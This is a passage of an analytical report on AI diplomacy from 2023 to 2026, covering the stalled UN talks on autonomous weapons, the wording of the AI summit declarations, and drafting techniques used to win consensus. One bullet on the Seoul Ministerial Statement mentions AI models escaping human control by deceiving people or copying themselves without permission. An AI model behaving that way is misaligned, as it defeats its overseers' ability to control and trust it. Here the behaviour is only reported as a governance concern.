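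India asked for enough time to "continue deliberations" and warned against stigmatising new technologies or creating parallel sets of rules. In a brief statement, Israel welcomed the report, stressed that the elements did not prejudge the nature of any outcome, and said it was ready to continue under whatever mandate the parties agreed.

In September, China said it supported developing rules for emerging technologies within the convention. It expected "consensus-based negotiations" to produce an acceptable mandate, referring to negotiations over the mandate itself rather than a treaty. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations told AFP that China maintained a "carefully cultivated ambiguity". The Guardian later listed China among the states that supported a new protocol or were open to one, though China had said neither in September.

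Several other states wanted more than Russia did but would accept less than a treaty. Switzerland wanted a binding instrument but was open to combining binding and political parts. France said it could support a mandate to negotiate and would work towards any mandate that everyone could accept. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, a Romanian summary of the Guardian's reporting, lists France, Germany, the UK, Japan, South Korea and Turkey among the opponents of new binding law. That may oversimplify France's position, since Head Topics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse* reports that France was promoting a hybrid of binding and non-binding provisions.

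Singapore made the best case for patience, arguing that a premature treaty would achieve little if the states that build these weapons did not join. South Africa wanted negotiations but also warned against moving them to another forum. Such statements helped Russia by showing it that some treaty supporters would be reluctant to negotiate elsewhere if it kept blocking negotiations within the convention.

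### A week without an agenda

Russia began raising procedural objections before the conference. On 12 and 13 November the parties to two of the protocols held their annual meetings, and Russia would not approve the agendas unless observers spoke only in a single slot at the end of the day. It also wanted the whole slot to stop if any state complained that an observer was being political. Russia's main target was the European Union, which has attended as an observer since 1995 and has often used its time to condemn the war in Ukraine. Ireland called the conditions "a prospective veto" over what observers could say, and the US and UK objected too. Løvold reported that both meetings ended without an agenda.

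The same thing happened when the Seventh Review Conference opened on Monday 16 November. Russia objected to observers taking part, and proceedings stopped before noon. Six hours later the conference president, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, was still looking for a solution. States spent much of the week in informal meetings behind closed doors, and the president had to cancel several formal ones.

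Campaigners suspected that Russia wanted to avoid criticism over its alleged use of autonomous weapons in Ukraine, while diplomats told the Guardian that Russia was deliberately obstructing the talks. Russia may well have had both aims. Because of the delay, the conference also never reviewed how states were carrying out the convention's existing rules, a task unrelated to autonomous weapons. On the last day, the delegation from Egypt, one of the non-members kept out of the negotiations, shouted at the conference president.

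### The night session

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening treaty negotiations. According to the Guardian, they wanted to finish within a year. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a slower proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028.

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, traces what happened to that second proposal.

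| Time | What the draft asked the group to do |
| --- | --- |
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate" a "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments", all still in brackets |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mostly to codify existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate a protocol, then an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol", then one with "binding and non-binding elements" |
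| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

Nobody seemed sure what a "framework protocol" was, because the convention is already a framework. By two in the morning, treaty supporters had dropped any promise that the instrument would be binding. Russia still objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and both terms were removed.

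Delegates had to cram into a smaller room upstairs because technicians needed the main hall for the opening ceremony of the world chess championship. Before midnight they spent what was meant to be a short break huddled around Russia's representative, and later fifteen of them held whispered talks on a staircase, according to Head Topics' *UN killer robots talks run into overtime as Russia blocks consensus*, a rewrite of AFP's reporting. The head of the Russian delegation reportedly said that he had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. If that was true, no rewording that kept the word "negotiations" could have worked that night, but nobody in Geneva could check whether he was bluffing.

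### What "elaborate" allows

The conference adopted a mandate for the group "to elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". A News reported that the group will work on how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and on other possible measures before making its recommendation on legal form in 2028.

States with a mandate to "elaborate" an instrument can draft a complete text, including a treaty. In 2019 the General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the committee completed the text five years later. In Geneva, though, delegates treated "elaborate" as weaker than "negotiate". New Zealand had called in September for the group to move "from discussion and elaboration to negotiation". At the same meeting the United States had spoken of "the elaboration of an instrument", which is very close to the wording the conference adopted.

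Under the 2021 mandate, the group was to elaborate "possible measures", and in 2023 it was to formulate "elements of an instrument". Five years after the first of these, the mandate again uses "elaborate", but this time for the instrument itself. A state that wants to stop at a list of principles will find that position harder to defend in 2028.

The loss of the word "negotiate" set back supporters of a treaty, but they can overstate how much. Even with a mandate to negotiate a protocol, Russia could have refused the protocol at the end. But the mandate would have settled in advance what the group was working towards, and a state that then blocked the result would have had to explain why it had agreed to start. Without it, opponents can spend two years arguing about whether the text should bind anyone.

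### Who blocked stronger language

The News International names the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents of binding commitments. Løvold blames Russia and the United States in his headline, but in his opening sentence he attributes the failure to Russia's refusal to accept the word "negotiate". According to the Guardian, Russia led the opposition, and American delegates, unlike the Russians, looked for a text everyone could accept. One diplomat told AFP during the final night that "only one delegation" was actively opposing a process focused on negotiations.

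These accounts are fairly consistent, since a government can oppose a treaty without blocking the text. All three governments opposed a treaty, and Israel had voted against the General Assembly's call for negotiations. But Russia is the only state that Løvold or AFP describes as holding out at the end, and neither reports an Israeli objection that night.

The American role is harder to judge. The United States had helped to weaken the September report, and Løvold says it gradually weakened the draft during the week as well. Frederico Meyer, Brazil's ambassador, insisted that "nobody's innocent" and suggested that other countries were behind Russia. Even if the United States was silent on the last night, that would prove little, since Russia was already blocking the text. Given its own proposal, the United States would probably have refused a mandate for a binding protocol even if Russia had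 agreed to one. It might well have accepted the two o'clock draft, which left the legal form open. All of this happened in private, and the diplomats who described it had an interest in blaming Russia.

### Achievement or missed opportunity

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, and Thöni both called the outcome a "significant achievement". A News quoted Nakamitsu as saying that the possibility of a binding instrument "is still open; it's not closed". Alabama Public Radio's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* reported that she also conceded the outcome could be seen as a glass half full or half empty, since the Secretary-General had wanted a binding deal by the end of 2026.

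The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted what it saw as a missed opportunity. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down". Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, complained that states had agreed to "just talk about the issue, for the 14th year".

Nakamitsu and Thöni are right that the mandate goes further than those of 2021 and 2023, and on the Monday it had looked possible that the conference would produce nothing. A better mandate was probably not available in Geneva, at least not that week, although the phrase "missed opportunity" suggests otherwise. Russia had said in September that it saw no case for new prohibitions, and it gave no sign of changing its position. By Saturday morning, treaty supporters were choosing between a weak mandate and none. Brazil had earlier ruled out merely continuing the old talks, but Meyer told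 journalists that states could not leave "with empty hands".

Treaty supporters did have something to bargain with. The group's mandate had run out, and Russia wanted a new one because it thought discussing these weapons anywhere else would be counterproductive. Supporters could have threatened to let the group lapse. Panama had hinted at this in September, when it questioned whether a group without a negotiating mandate was worth the money and suggested limiting it to five days of meetings. But the threat would have worked only if Russia believed supporters would carry it out, and too many of them had praised the convention as the right place for the talks.

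The critics have a stronger case about the next two years. The same states will still be able to block a text in 2028, and the expert group's last text lost some of its most widely supported provisions in its final week. A binding protocol would need Russia and the United States to accept what both have resisted so far. The first sign of progress in 2027 would be the return of the provisions on predictability and traceability to the draft.

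## The AI summit declarations from Bletchley to New Delhi

No state can hold up a text at the AI summits the way Russia did in Geneva, because the host can publish it without that state's name. The four summits between November 2023 and February 2026 produced five main texts because Seoul produced two, a leaders' declaration and a longer ministerial statement the next day.

### Who endorsed each text

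The number of endorsers depends on when they are counted. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 28 countries and the EU. New Zealand joined almost a year later. For the Paris summit, The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reported 58 countries on the day, and HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* gives a later total of 64 signatories, including the Vatican and two regional organisations.

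The New Delhi declaration initially had the backing of 86 countries and two international organisations, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). By the end of May, the list kept by India's Ministry of External Affairs had 92 names: 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development (a UN agency). The figure of 92 countries in some accounts wrongly includes the two organisations.

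| Text | Endorsers at release | Later count | US | China | UK |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU (1 November 2023) | 29 countries and the EU (23 October 2024) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul Declaration | 10 countries and the EU (21 May 2024) | – | Yes | No | Yes |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 27 countries and the EU (22 May 2024) | – | Yes | No | Yes |
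| Paris statement | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission (11 February 2025) | 64 signatories in all | No | Yes | No |
| New Delhi declaration | 86 countries and 2 organisations (21 February 2026) | 90 countries and 2 organisations (31 May 2026) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The United States and Britain have endorsed every summit text except the one from Paris, and China has endorsed all but the two from Seoul.

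### The clauses side by side

| Subject | Bletchley | Seoul Declaration | Seoul Ministerial Statement | Paris | New Delhi |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophic risk | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Only a "broad range of risks" | "Severe risks", including help with chemical or biological weapons and evasion of human oversight | None; the only risks named are to information integrity | None |
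| Testing | Developers have a strong responsibility for safety, including through testing | Support for safety institutes, but nothing on testing itself | Governments have a growing role in promoting external evaluations | Nothing beyond a note of earlier voluntary commitments | A voluntary platform for sharing tools and benchmarks |
| Thresholds | None | None | A plan to identify the point at which risks become severe | None | None |
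| United Nations | Only its development goals | One of several bodies to work with | A Security Council resolution on weapons, and the development goals | A promise to start a UN dialogue and scientific panel | None |
| Capability restraint | None | None | None | None | None |

The Seoul ministers came closest to capability restraint. They planned to identify thresholds at which the risks of developing, as well as using, a frontier model would be severe "without appropriate mitigations". But they did not say what should happen when a model reaches a threshold. A developer with good enough safeguards could presumably carry on, and the ministers did not tell developers without them to stop.

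### Why Bletchley could name catastrophic harm

The British government announced the agreement on 1 November 2023, the first day of the summit. Its press release described talks as still under way (UK government, 2023), so officials must have settled the declaration's wording before the ministers met.

In the most quoted sentence of the Bletchley Declaration, the signatories recognised a potential for catastrophic harm, "either deliberate or unintentional", from the most capable models. Because this sentence only described what might happen, a government could agree with it without promising to do anything. The signatories qualified the parts about action, writing "where appropriate" or "as appropriate" five times. On frontier risks, they resolved to "identify, understand and as appropriate act". They also recognised that their policies might differ according to national circumstances. China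 could therefore sign without letting foreigners test its models, and the United States could sign without passing a law.

*For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays from Carnegie India, notes that countries and companies at Bletchley also agreed to state-led testing of new models before release. China would have found that promise much harder to accept, but it is not in the declaration. The chair recorded it in a separate statement about one session, so a country could endorse the declaration without agreeing to the testing.

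The rest of the declaration offered something to most of the governments present. Developing countries got a passage on building their AI capacity, and governments wary of regulation got a reference to a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach. The text mentions human rights, which China has often accepted in UN documents, but does not mention democracy.

Careful wording alone did not produce the Bletchley declaration. The UK had called the summit to discuss the dangers of frontier AI, and the Biden administration was willing to discuss them. The Trump administration would probably have refused the same wording. Speaking for that administration in New Delhi, Michael Kratsios complained about AI policy that focuses on "safety and speculative risks" (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026).

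### What China declined in Seoul

No Chinese leader took part in the leaders' session that produced the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), so China's absence from the declaration was not exactly a refusal. The leaders who issued it came from the G7 countries, Australia, South Korea, Singapore and the EU. They undertook to protect "democratic values" and to keep supporting the G7's code of conduct for developers. They mentioned the UN alongside the G7, the OECD and the Council of Europe, but China is not a member of those last three.

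China did send a representative to the ministers' meeting the next day, but it is not among the countries named in the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). The ministers who are named went well beyond Bletchley:

- They recognised an increasing role for governments in promoting "credible external evaluations" of potentially dangerous frontier models developed in their countries.
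- They planned to work on thresholds with companies and researchers, and to have proposals ready before the Paris summit.
- They planned to share evaluation datasets and write testing guidelines through their AI safety institutes, the state bodies that test advanced models.
- They described how a model might escape human control, for example by deceiving people or by copying itself without permission.

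China's reasons have to be inferred. External evaluation is a more likely obstacle than the subject itself, because it might have brought outsiders into Chinese laboratories, whereas China had already accepted a warning about "issues of control" at Bletchley six months before. The ministers also presented their statement as a way to implement priorities discussed on the first day, and China would have had little reason to carry out an agenda that the G7 and its partners had set without it. The lack of a central role for the UN can't be the whole explanation, since Bletchley had not given it one either.

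However, a country's absence from the ministers' list does not prove that it objected. Brazil and Ireland had also endorsed the Bletchley declaration, and they are missing from the list too. Ireland presumably did not object to the text, because the EU's representative endorsed it.

### The American and British refusals in Paris

China rejoined the signatories in Paris, but the United States and the UK did not sign. France and India, the co-chairs, had steered the summit towards access to AI, jobs, energy use and market concentration. The statement has one short paragraph on safety, near the end, in which the signatories praised the Bletchley and Seoul meetings and promised to keep addressing risks to information integrity. It does not include the threshold proposals that ministers had planned for Paris.

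Vance's speech is the main public source for the American position, but he did not discuss the statement clause by clause. The only account of a specific objection comes from an unnamed official of a country that signed, who was present for the talks on the text. The official said that language about multilateralism put the Americans off, according to Unique Tokens' *US and UK refuse to sign summit declaration on AI*, which appears to repost a Financial Times report. One of the statement's priorities was to reinforce international cooperation to coordinate international governance.

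This account is second-hand and anonymous, and the official had taken the other side. But it fits what the administration has said since. Kratsios complained a year later about "risk-focused obsessions, such as climate or equity", and the Paris statement has "inclusive" and "sustainable" in its title. He also singled out the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the Paris signatories had promised to start, as having an atmosphere of fear.

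The British government's reasons included complaints about practical clarity and national security. A representative of the prime minister also said that Britain would "only ever sign up to initiatives that are in UK national interests", eWeek reported. Someone close to the government told the press that the wording was "too restrictive", which is almost the opposite of complaining that it lacked clarity.

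Britain declined to sign the Paris declaration in 2025, citing gaps on global governance and security. Those reasons look weaker in hindsight, because in 2026 Britain endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which has less on global governance than the Paris text and only a brief passage on security. A wish to avoid splitting from Washington would explain both decisions, but that is an inference from which countries signed each declaration.

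France made almost no late changes to win either country over. The draft that the Council of the European Union sent to delegations on 7 February 2025 is nearly identical to the final statement. In the draft, participants had "worked towards a mapping" of existing AI governance, while in the final version they only took note of such efforts. Either France was unwilling to make concessions for the missing signatures, or it thought that small edits would not be enough. If the official was right about multilateralism, France would have had to remove one of the statement's main themes.

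### How New Delhi won the United States back

India had hoped to publish its declaration on Friday 20 February 2026. That day the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, told reporters that the text already had more than 70 signatories. "We are just trying to maximise the number," he said, according to eNCA's *AI summit statement delayed to 'maximise' signatories* (2026). Rediff's *India AI Impact Summit Declaration Signed* (2026) reported that he hoped to pass 80 and noted that the Paris declaration had about 60. The text was still unpublished on Saturday afternoon, according to Arab News' *Global AI summit in India still without final statement* (2026), but it came out later that day.

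The evidence supports Vaishnaw's explanation for the delay rather than a dispute over wording. The Council of the European Union circulated a draft dated 10 February that matches the final declaration except for spelling, grammar and a blank for the number of countries, which the final version omits. Vaishnaw also said on the Friday that all the major countries had already signed. India seems to have gained about 15 more endorsements in the extra day simply by asking for them.

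Because the wording was fixed by 10 February, Kratsios knew what his government was about to endorse when he rejected global governance ten days later. He wasn't condemning the declaration, and he had little in it to condemn:

- It contains the word "voluntary" ten times.
- The signatories promise to respect "national sovereignty", and they do not mention the UN.
- A section on energy use is about efficiency rather than sustainability.
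- The word "safety" does not appear at all, as Singh and colleagues point out.

Some news reports described the declaration as cautious on misinformation, surveillance and new pathogens, but it mentions none of these.

At least some of these features came out of bargaining. The consultancy DGA Group reports in *AI Impact Summit Raises India’s Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026) that a planned "AI Safety Commons" became the "Trusted AI Commons" during the negotiations. It also thinks India softened certain provisions under external pressure, but doesn't name the country that applied it. The United States is the most likely source, given its record in Paris, though nobody has published its comments on the draft.

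The declaration also fitted what Washington wanted to promote. It is mostly about spreading the use of AI, and Kratsios had come to offer American chips, models and financing to countries that want to use more of it. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) interprets the American endorsement as support for cooperation that stays voluntary and non-binding.

On 20 February the two governments signed a separate bilateral declaration promising an approach to AI that was "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation", according to Aletihad (2026). India also joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure AI supply chains. Refusing the host's main text on the same visit would have been awkward, and the United States gave up very little by signing it.

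China endorsed the declaration too, despite sending a small delegation. So did Russia and Ukraine, and Iran and Israel. DGA Group reports that the EU endorsed the declaration but withheld support for some of the summit's other products because it thought they duplicated work at the UN. The drafters had made this easy by asking signatories only to "take note" of most of these products. Only 25 countries and organisations endorsed one of them, a charter on spreading access to AI, according to Singh and colleagues, but all 92 signatories of the declaration took note of it.

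### The military AI summits

The AI summits do not cover military uses, which are the subject of a separate series on responsible AI in the military domain, known as REAIM. The Netherlands and South Korea started it in The Hague in February 2023, where about 60 states, including the United States and China, endorsed a call to action. A similar number endorsed a "blueprint for action" in Seoul in September 2024, but China did not. At the third summit, in the Spanish city of A Coruña in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 states present endorsed the text, and neither the United States nor China was among them.

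Under a consensus rule, any of the 50 other states could have blocked that text. Open signature allowed 35 states to adopt it, but two of the world's strongest military powers have not accepted its principles, which may make signatories that fear them reluctant to hold back on their own. Anyone can also see from the number of signatories how far support has fallen.

The United States declined the A Coruña text about two weeks before it endorsed the New Delhi declaration. The same administration made both decisions, and it probably treated the texts differently because of their subjects. Even a nonbinding promise about how armed forces use AI might restrict something the American government wants to do, whereas the New Delhi declaration contains little, if anything, that would.

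A host that uses open signature can therefore publish a text that most of its guests would not endorse, as Spain did, or one that almost anyone could endorse, as India did.

### Did wider endorsement weaken the safety content?

At Bletchley in 2023, 28 countries acknowledged that AI could cause catastrophic harm. At New Delhi in 2026, 90 countries endorsed a declaration that doesn't contain the word "safety". The host seems to have given up substance to gain more signatures.

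The Seoul summit produced two texts within two days, and the ministers' text, with 27 countries, is much stronger on safety than the leaders' text, with ten. This doesn't fit the idea that wording must be weakened to win more signatories. The difference may partly reflect who issued each text, because leaders tend to keep theirs short and general and leave the detail to ministers. Even so, the ministers added 17 countries without having to weaken their text to match the leaders' wording.

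The lists of endorsers suggest that newcomers did not force the weaker wording on the original group. All of the 28 Bletchley countries except Nigeria and Turkey also endorsed the New Delhi declaration, so the original group does not seem to have been unhappy with it. Most of the countries that joined later, such as Bhutan, Fiji and Paraguay, have no frontier developers to protect and had no obvious reason to fight to keep out a sentence about catastrophic harm.

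The rival explanation is that governments and hosts changed. The United States endorsed three texts with safety commitments under Biden, then refused the Paris statement three weeks after Trump took office. Hosts changed both the agenda and the guest list. Britain called its meeting the AI Safety Summit, France the AI Action Summit, and India the AI Impact Summit, with inclusive growth as a main theme, as DW recounts. A host picks the topics and writes the first draft before any country signs. India had a working group on "Safe and Trusted AI", but the matching section of the declaration is headed "Secure and Trusted AI".

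The host seems to have mattered even before the American presidency changed hands. France had already broadened the Paris summit well beyond safety when the EU's governments authorised negotiations on its texts on 2 December 2024, while Biden was still president. The Paris statement also shows that weak safety language does not guarantee wide support, since it contains far less on safety than the Seoul Ministerial Statement and the United States and Britain still did not sign it.

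Changes of government and host probably explain most of the decline. The pursuit of signatures played some part in New Delhi, where India wanted a record number and wanted the United States to sign again. If India gave up the "AI Safety Commons" to gain support, it was more likely to win over one powerful country than dozens of small ones. That would fit the veto model better than a general rule about the number of signatories, although no state had a formal veto.

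Five texts are too few to settle the question. A clean test would require a host that cared about safety to seek 90 endorsements for wording as strong as that of the Seoul Ministerial Statement, and no host has tried to do this.

### What outlasted the meetings

The plans in the declarations have a poor record of being carried out. The Seoul ministers' threshold proposals were off the agenda by the Paris summit. The Trusted AI Commons had not yet launched publicly when DGA Group wrote about it just after the New Delhi summit. Two other products of the early summits have lasted.

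The International AI Safety Report began as a "State of the Science" report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI. After Bletchley, the British government told Parliament that Yoshua Bengio would lead it. Ministers at the Seoul summit had seen an interim version and welcomed the prospect of a final one. Bengio's team published the full report in January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit, and a second edition in February 2026, shortly before the New Delhi summit.

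The other is a network of state institutes that test advanced models. Britain launched the first AI Safety Institute at the time of the Bletchley summit, and the United States, Singapore and the EU set up similar bodies. In Seoul, the ten countries and the EU that issued the leaders' declaration also backed coordination between governments on safety science in the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reported that they also agreed to launch an international network of institutes.

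Britain renamed its institute, and months later, in June 2025, the United States turned its own into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Singh and colleagues say the newer institutes concentrate on national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological threats, and they call this a broadening of scope. The scope has narrowed in one respect, though, because the institutes have moved away from concerns such as bias. The focus on security is also less of a break with Bletchley than the new names suggest, since the signatories there had singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of special concern.

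Neither the Paris statement nor the New Delhi declaration mentions the report or the network of institutes. The "International Network of AI for Science Institutions" in the New Delhi text is a separate project for using AI in scientific research. The report and the institutes continued without the later declarations' support because governments had given them staff, money and a job to do. Each institute answers to its own government, so it can keep testing models whether or not the next summit host mentions it, but that government can also rename, redirect or close it without asking the others.

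### The next summit

After Switzerland's 2027 summit, the United Arab Emirates will host the next one, according to the consultancy DGA Group, which expects future hosts to emphasise practical local results. Singh and colleagues think the turn towards development and access will be hard to reverse in Geneva. *Building momentum from Delhi to Geneva*, by Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and civil society groups, calls for going beyond high-level statements to sustained work on consistent safety standards.

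Switzerland has endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, the Seoul Ministerial Statement and the New Delhi declaration, so its record is compatible with either strong safety language or none. Judging by Paris and New Delhi, officials will settle the wording in the weeks before the leaders arrive. To bring back the warning about catastrophic harm, a Swiss drafter could quote a sentence that the United States and China have both endorsed, though the current American administration would probably still object. Wording on cyberattacks and biological weapons might have a better chance, because the administration still accepts the word "security".

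## Drafting techniques that bring opposed parties to one text

Drafters can keep a reluctant government in a text with a change as mild as replacing "safety" with "security". They can also trade one clause for another, choose words that each side reads differently, let each government announce the agreement in its own terms, shorten the text, or leave the hardest part unwritten. These techniques all make agreement easier, but most make the resulting text harder to use afterwards.

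### Package deals

A package deal combines clauses that would each fail alone but that all the parties accept together. Suppose governments A and B are negotiating by consensus. A wants a clause that limits AI capabilities, and B wants one that gives it access to computing power. Each would block the other's clause if that clause alone left it worse off than no text at all. Both can accept the two clauses together if each gains more from its own clause than it loses from the other's.

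| Clause | Worth to A | Worth to B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Restraint | +3 | −2 |
| Access | −1 | +4 |
| Both together | +2 | +2 |

Government B would block the restraint clause if it stood alone, and government A would block the access clause. Combining the two clauses leaves each government two points better off, because each gains more from the clause it wants than it loses from the other. If B lost five points from the restraint clause instead of two, it would also refuse the package.

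The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which 130 states voted to adopt in 1982, was a large package deal. Naval powers wanted free passage through straits, coastal states wanted control of fish and oil up to 200 nautical miles from shore, and developing countries wanted a share of the minerals on the deep seabed. To hold the bargain together, the negotiators barred states from opting out of articles they disliked, with few exceptions.

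The United States voted against the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea because of its rules on seabed mining. A year later, President Reagan announced that the country would still follow the convention's rules on traditional uses of the sea, such as navigation. The United States thus got much of what it wanted from the package without accepting the part it disliked. In 1994 other governments agreed to rewrite the mining rules, largely to meet the objections of industrial countries, but the United States still did not join.

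A package deal on AI that offers a party access in return for restraint could fail if that party can get access elsewhere. Suppose the party values access at four points and would lose two by accepting restraint. If another agreement already gave it three of those four points, the package would add only one, and the party would reject it. The General Assembly's 2024 resolution on AI capacity asked developing countries for no restraint, although the resolution itself supplies no computing power.

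Doubts about whether each side will deliver are a bigger problem. B might have to hold back its developers at once, while A shares computing power over several years. If B thinks A will deliver with probability p, the package is worth 4p − 2 to B, so B should accept only if p is above one half. A needs less trust, because if it is sure to bear the burden of providing access, it should accept as long as it sees more than a one-in-three chance that B will keep to the restraint. A declaration creates no legal duty, so each government has to judge the other by its record. Arab states accepted the nuclear treaty's indefinite extension in 1995 partly in return for a promise about the Middle East that is still unfulfilled.

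A third government can also upset the balance. If C dislikes restraint and has plenty of computing power, this package offers it nothing. The drafter then has to add a clause that C wants and A and B can tolerate, though each addition gives some government another reason to refuse the whole text.

### Words that each side can read its own way

Suppose instead that A wants developers to stop training when a model reaches a threshold, while B wants them to continue with extra safeguards. A drafter could write that developers "will take appropriate action" at the threshold. Both governments could accept this wording, and each could tell its parliament that it had won.

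Diplomats use the term "constructive ambiguity" for wording chosen so that opposed parties can each read it as consistent with their own position. It is more deliberate than ordinary vagueness, since each side has a definite reading in mind and usually knows the other's. The weapons talks ended with one example, the word "elaborate", which allows for a treaty but does not commit the parties to one.

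Vague wording mostly burdens whoever has to carry out the text. A developer whose model had just reached the threshold could not tell from "appropriate action" whether to stop, and A and B would resume their argument just when they most needed an answer.

### Parallel announcements

When two governments cannot agree on a word, each can publish its own text. The White House released a fact sheet late on 25 September 2026, after Trump's summit with Xi Jinping. It announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on AI's risks and benefits, and a channel for communicating about incidents (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The White House also said the two governments had agreed to call AI "super intelligence".

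Beijing's statement the next day called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). Reuters reported that Beijing said it valued Washington's use of the disputed term. This did not commit Beijing to using the term itself, so Trump could claim to have settled the name while Xi's officials went on saying "AI".

The two governments announced much the same thing under different names. They avoided a quarrel over the name, which does not affect the talks, by issuing separate texts.

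The method is riskier when the substance is unsettled, because governments that never negotiate a joint text may not discover what they disagree about. Berkowitz pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each government would tell the other. Both governments could say they were doing what they had announced and still disagree about when to use it. If an AI agent from an American laboratory got into a Chinese hospital's records, Chinese officials might expect a call within the hour, while American officials might consider it a matter for the company and its lawyers.

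Little progress was visible over the next two months. On 10 November, Bessent still described both the incident channel and the exchange of testing practices as plans. The White House had said the dialogue would next meet by November, but it is unclear whether that session took place. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen that month, and either government could count their meeting as the promised exchange, but a conversation between leaders is a poor substitute for officials comparing testing methods. It is also unclear whether the incident channel is working yet.

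### Renaming and thinning at APEC

The argument over the name resumed in Shenzhen, where APEC's 21 economies had to approve a single text. They replaced "AI" with "digital and emerging technologies", according to the Japanese news agency Jiji Press, apparently because the Trump administration wanted "SI" and other members did not.

APEC had used the word "AI" freely until then. In November 2025 its leaders named AI among the changes with "profound and long-term implications" for their economies and encouraged members to share their experience of adopting it (The Korea Herald, *Full text of 2025 APEC leaders' Gyeongju Declaration*, 2025). In July 2026 an APEC forum in Chengdu issued the *Statement on Promoting AI Development in the Asia-Pacific Region* (2026).

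In November, Taiwan's delegation told reporters that terms such as AI and SI were among the main disputes, according to UDN's *APEC「深圳展望」出爐 提供應鏈韌性、AI合作等方向* (2026). China had hoped for consensus by the evening of 17 November but did not reach it. The delegation warned against reducing the dispute to China against America, which fits Jiji's report that Washington disagreed with several members.

The leaders' text seems to use the word "AI" mainly in the name of an existing programme, the APEC AI Initiative for 2026 to 2030. On risk, the leaders encouraged members to address "deliberate misuse of digital and emerging technologies for malicious purposes", as quoted in TASS's *APEC to combat online fraud and AI-enabled crime*. UDN's Chinese summary of that passage mentions artificial intelligence, which the quoted wording does not.

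ABC Color reported that the leaders in Shenzhen only commended APEC's efforts to advance discussions on AI. China had wanted more. At the 2025 meeting, Xi (2025) had promoted a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization that would work on "governance rules and technological standards", in *Remarks by Chinese President Xi Jinping at Session II*.

Days before the summit, China also proposed a separate statement on the digital economy and AI. According to the Egyptian outlet Elbalad News (2026), it would have promoted wider use of AI for human wellbeing while addressing the risks of unsafe development. The Outlook's phrase "deliberate misuse" describes a different risk, such as a criminal using a finished model to run scams. It may not cover a laboratory that loses control of a model during training. Wording about misuse therefore leads naturally to controls on deployment but gives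 little guidance on how capable a model should be.

The concern about development may have gone into another document. Alongside the Outlook, the leaders adopted a statement on how emerging technologies can promote jobs and prosperity. It could be China's proposal under a new name, but neither its title nor the news accounts show whether it is.

Thinning, the removal of disputed words until nobody objects, gets a text adopted but makes it less useful. "Digital and emerging technologies" covers everything from mobile payments to frontier models, so a government could act on online fraud, ignore frontier AI and still say that it had followed the leaders' advice. In *Shenzhen APEC*, a critical column on the summit, Gurjit Singh (2026) wrote that the consensus wording appeared to conceal the differences over AI rather than resolve them. Chen Xu, who chaired the senior officials' talks, said that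 members had reached an important consensus after discussing "safe deployment and responsible application", according to CNA's *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says*. Both descriptions could be true if members reached consensus mostly by leaving things out.

Omissions also tend to carry over from one declaration to the next. Jiji Press' *APEC Leaders Omit WTO Role in Declaration for 2nd Straight Year* reported that the leaders had again left out the World Trade Organization. When Vietnam hosts APEC in 2027, its drafters will have a recent precedent for avoiding the word "AI" and older ones for using it.

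The change of title from "Declaration" to "Outlook" is harder to interpret. In August, China's vice-foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, said a "Shenzhen Declaration" would be the summit's most important outcome, according to China Daily's *Dalian meeting further boosts APEC cooperation* (2026). The leaders instead adopted a text that Xinhua presents as the *2026 APEC Leaders' Shenzhen Outlook* (2026). A source told Reuters that the host had made the change, and Taiwanese delegates said members were divided over it, as UDN's *APEC深圳峰會閉幕 會議提出「深圳展望」* (2026) also reported.

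A weaker title can make a text easier to accept, but China gave no public reason for this one. It may have wanted a name that suited Xi's plans for an "Asia-Pacific community". China also did not drop the old title entirely. Global Times' *Xi charts new blueprint for Asia-Pacific development at APEC meeting in Shenzhen* (2026) calls the text a Leaders' Declaration that "sets out the Shenzhen Outlook", and APEC's website (2026) also lists it as a declaration. The altered AI passage is better evidence of disagreement than the title.

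### Agreements that nobody writes down

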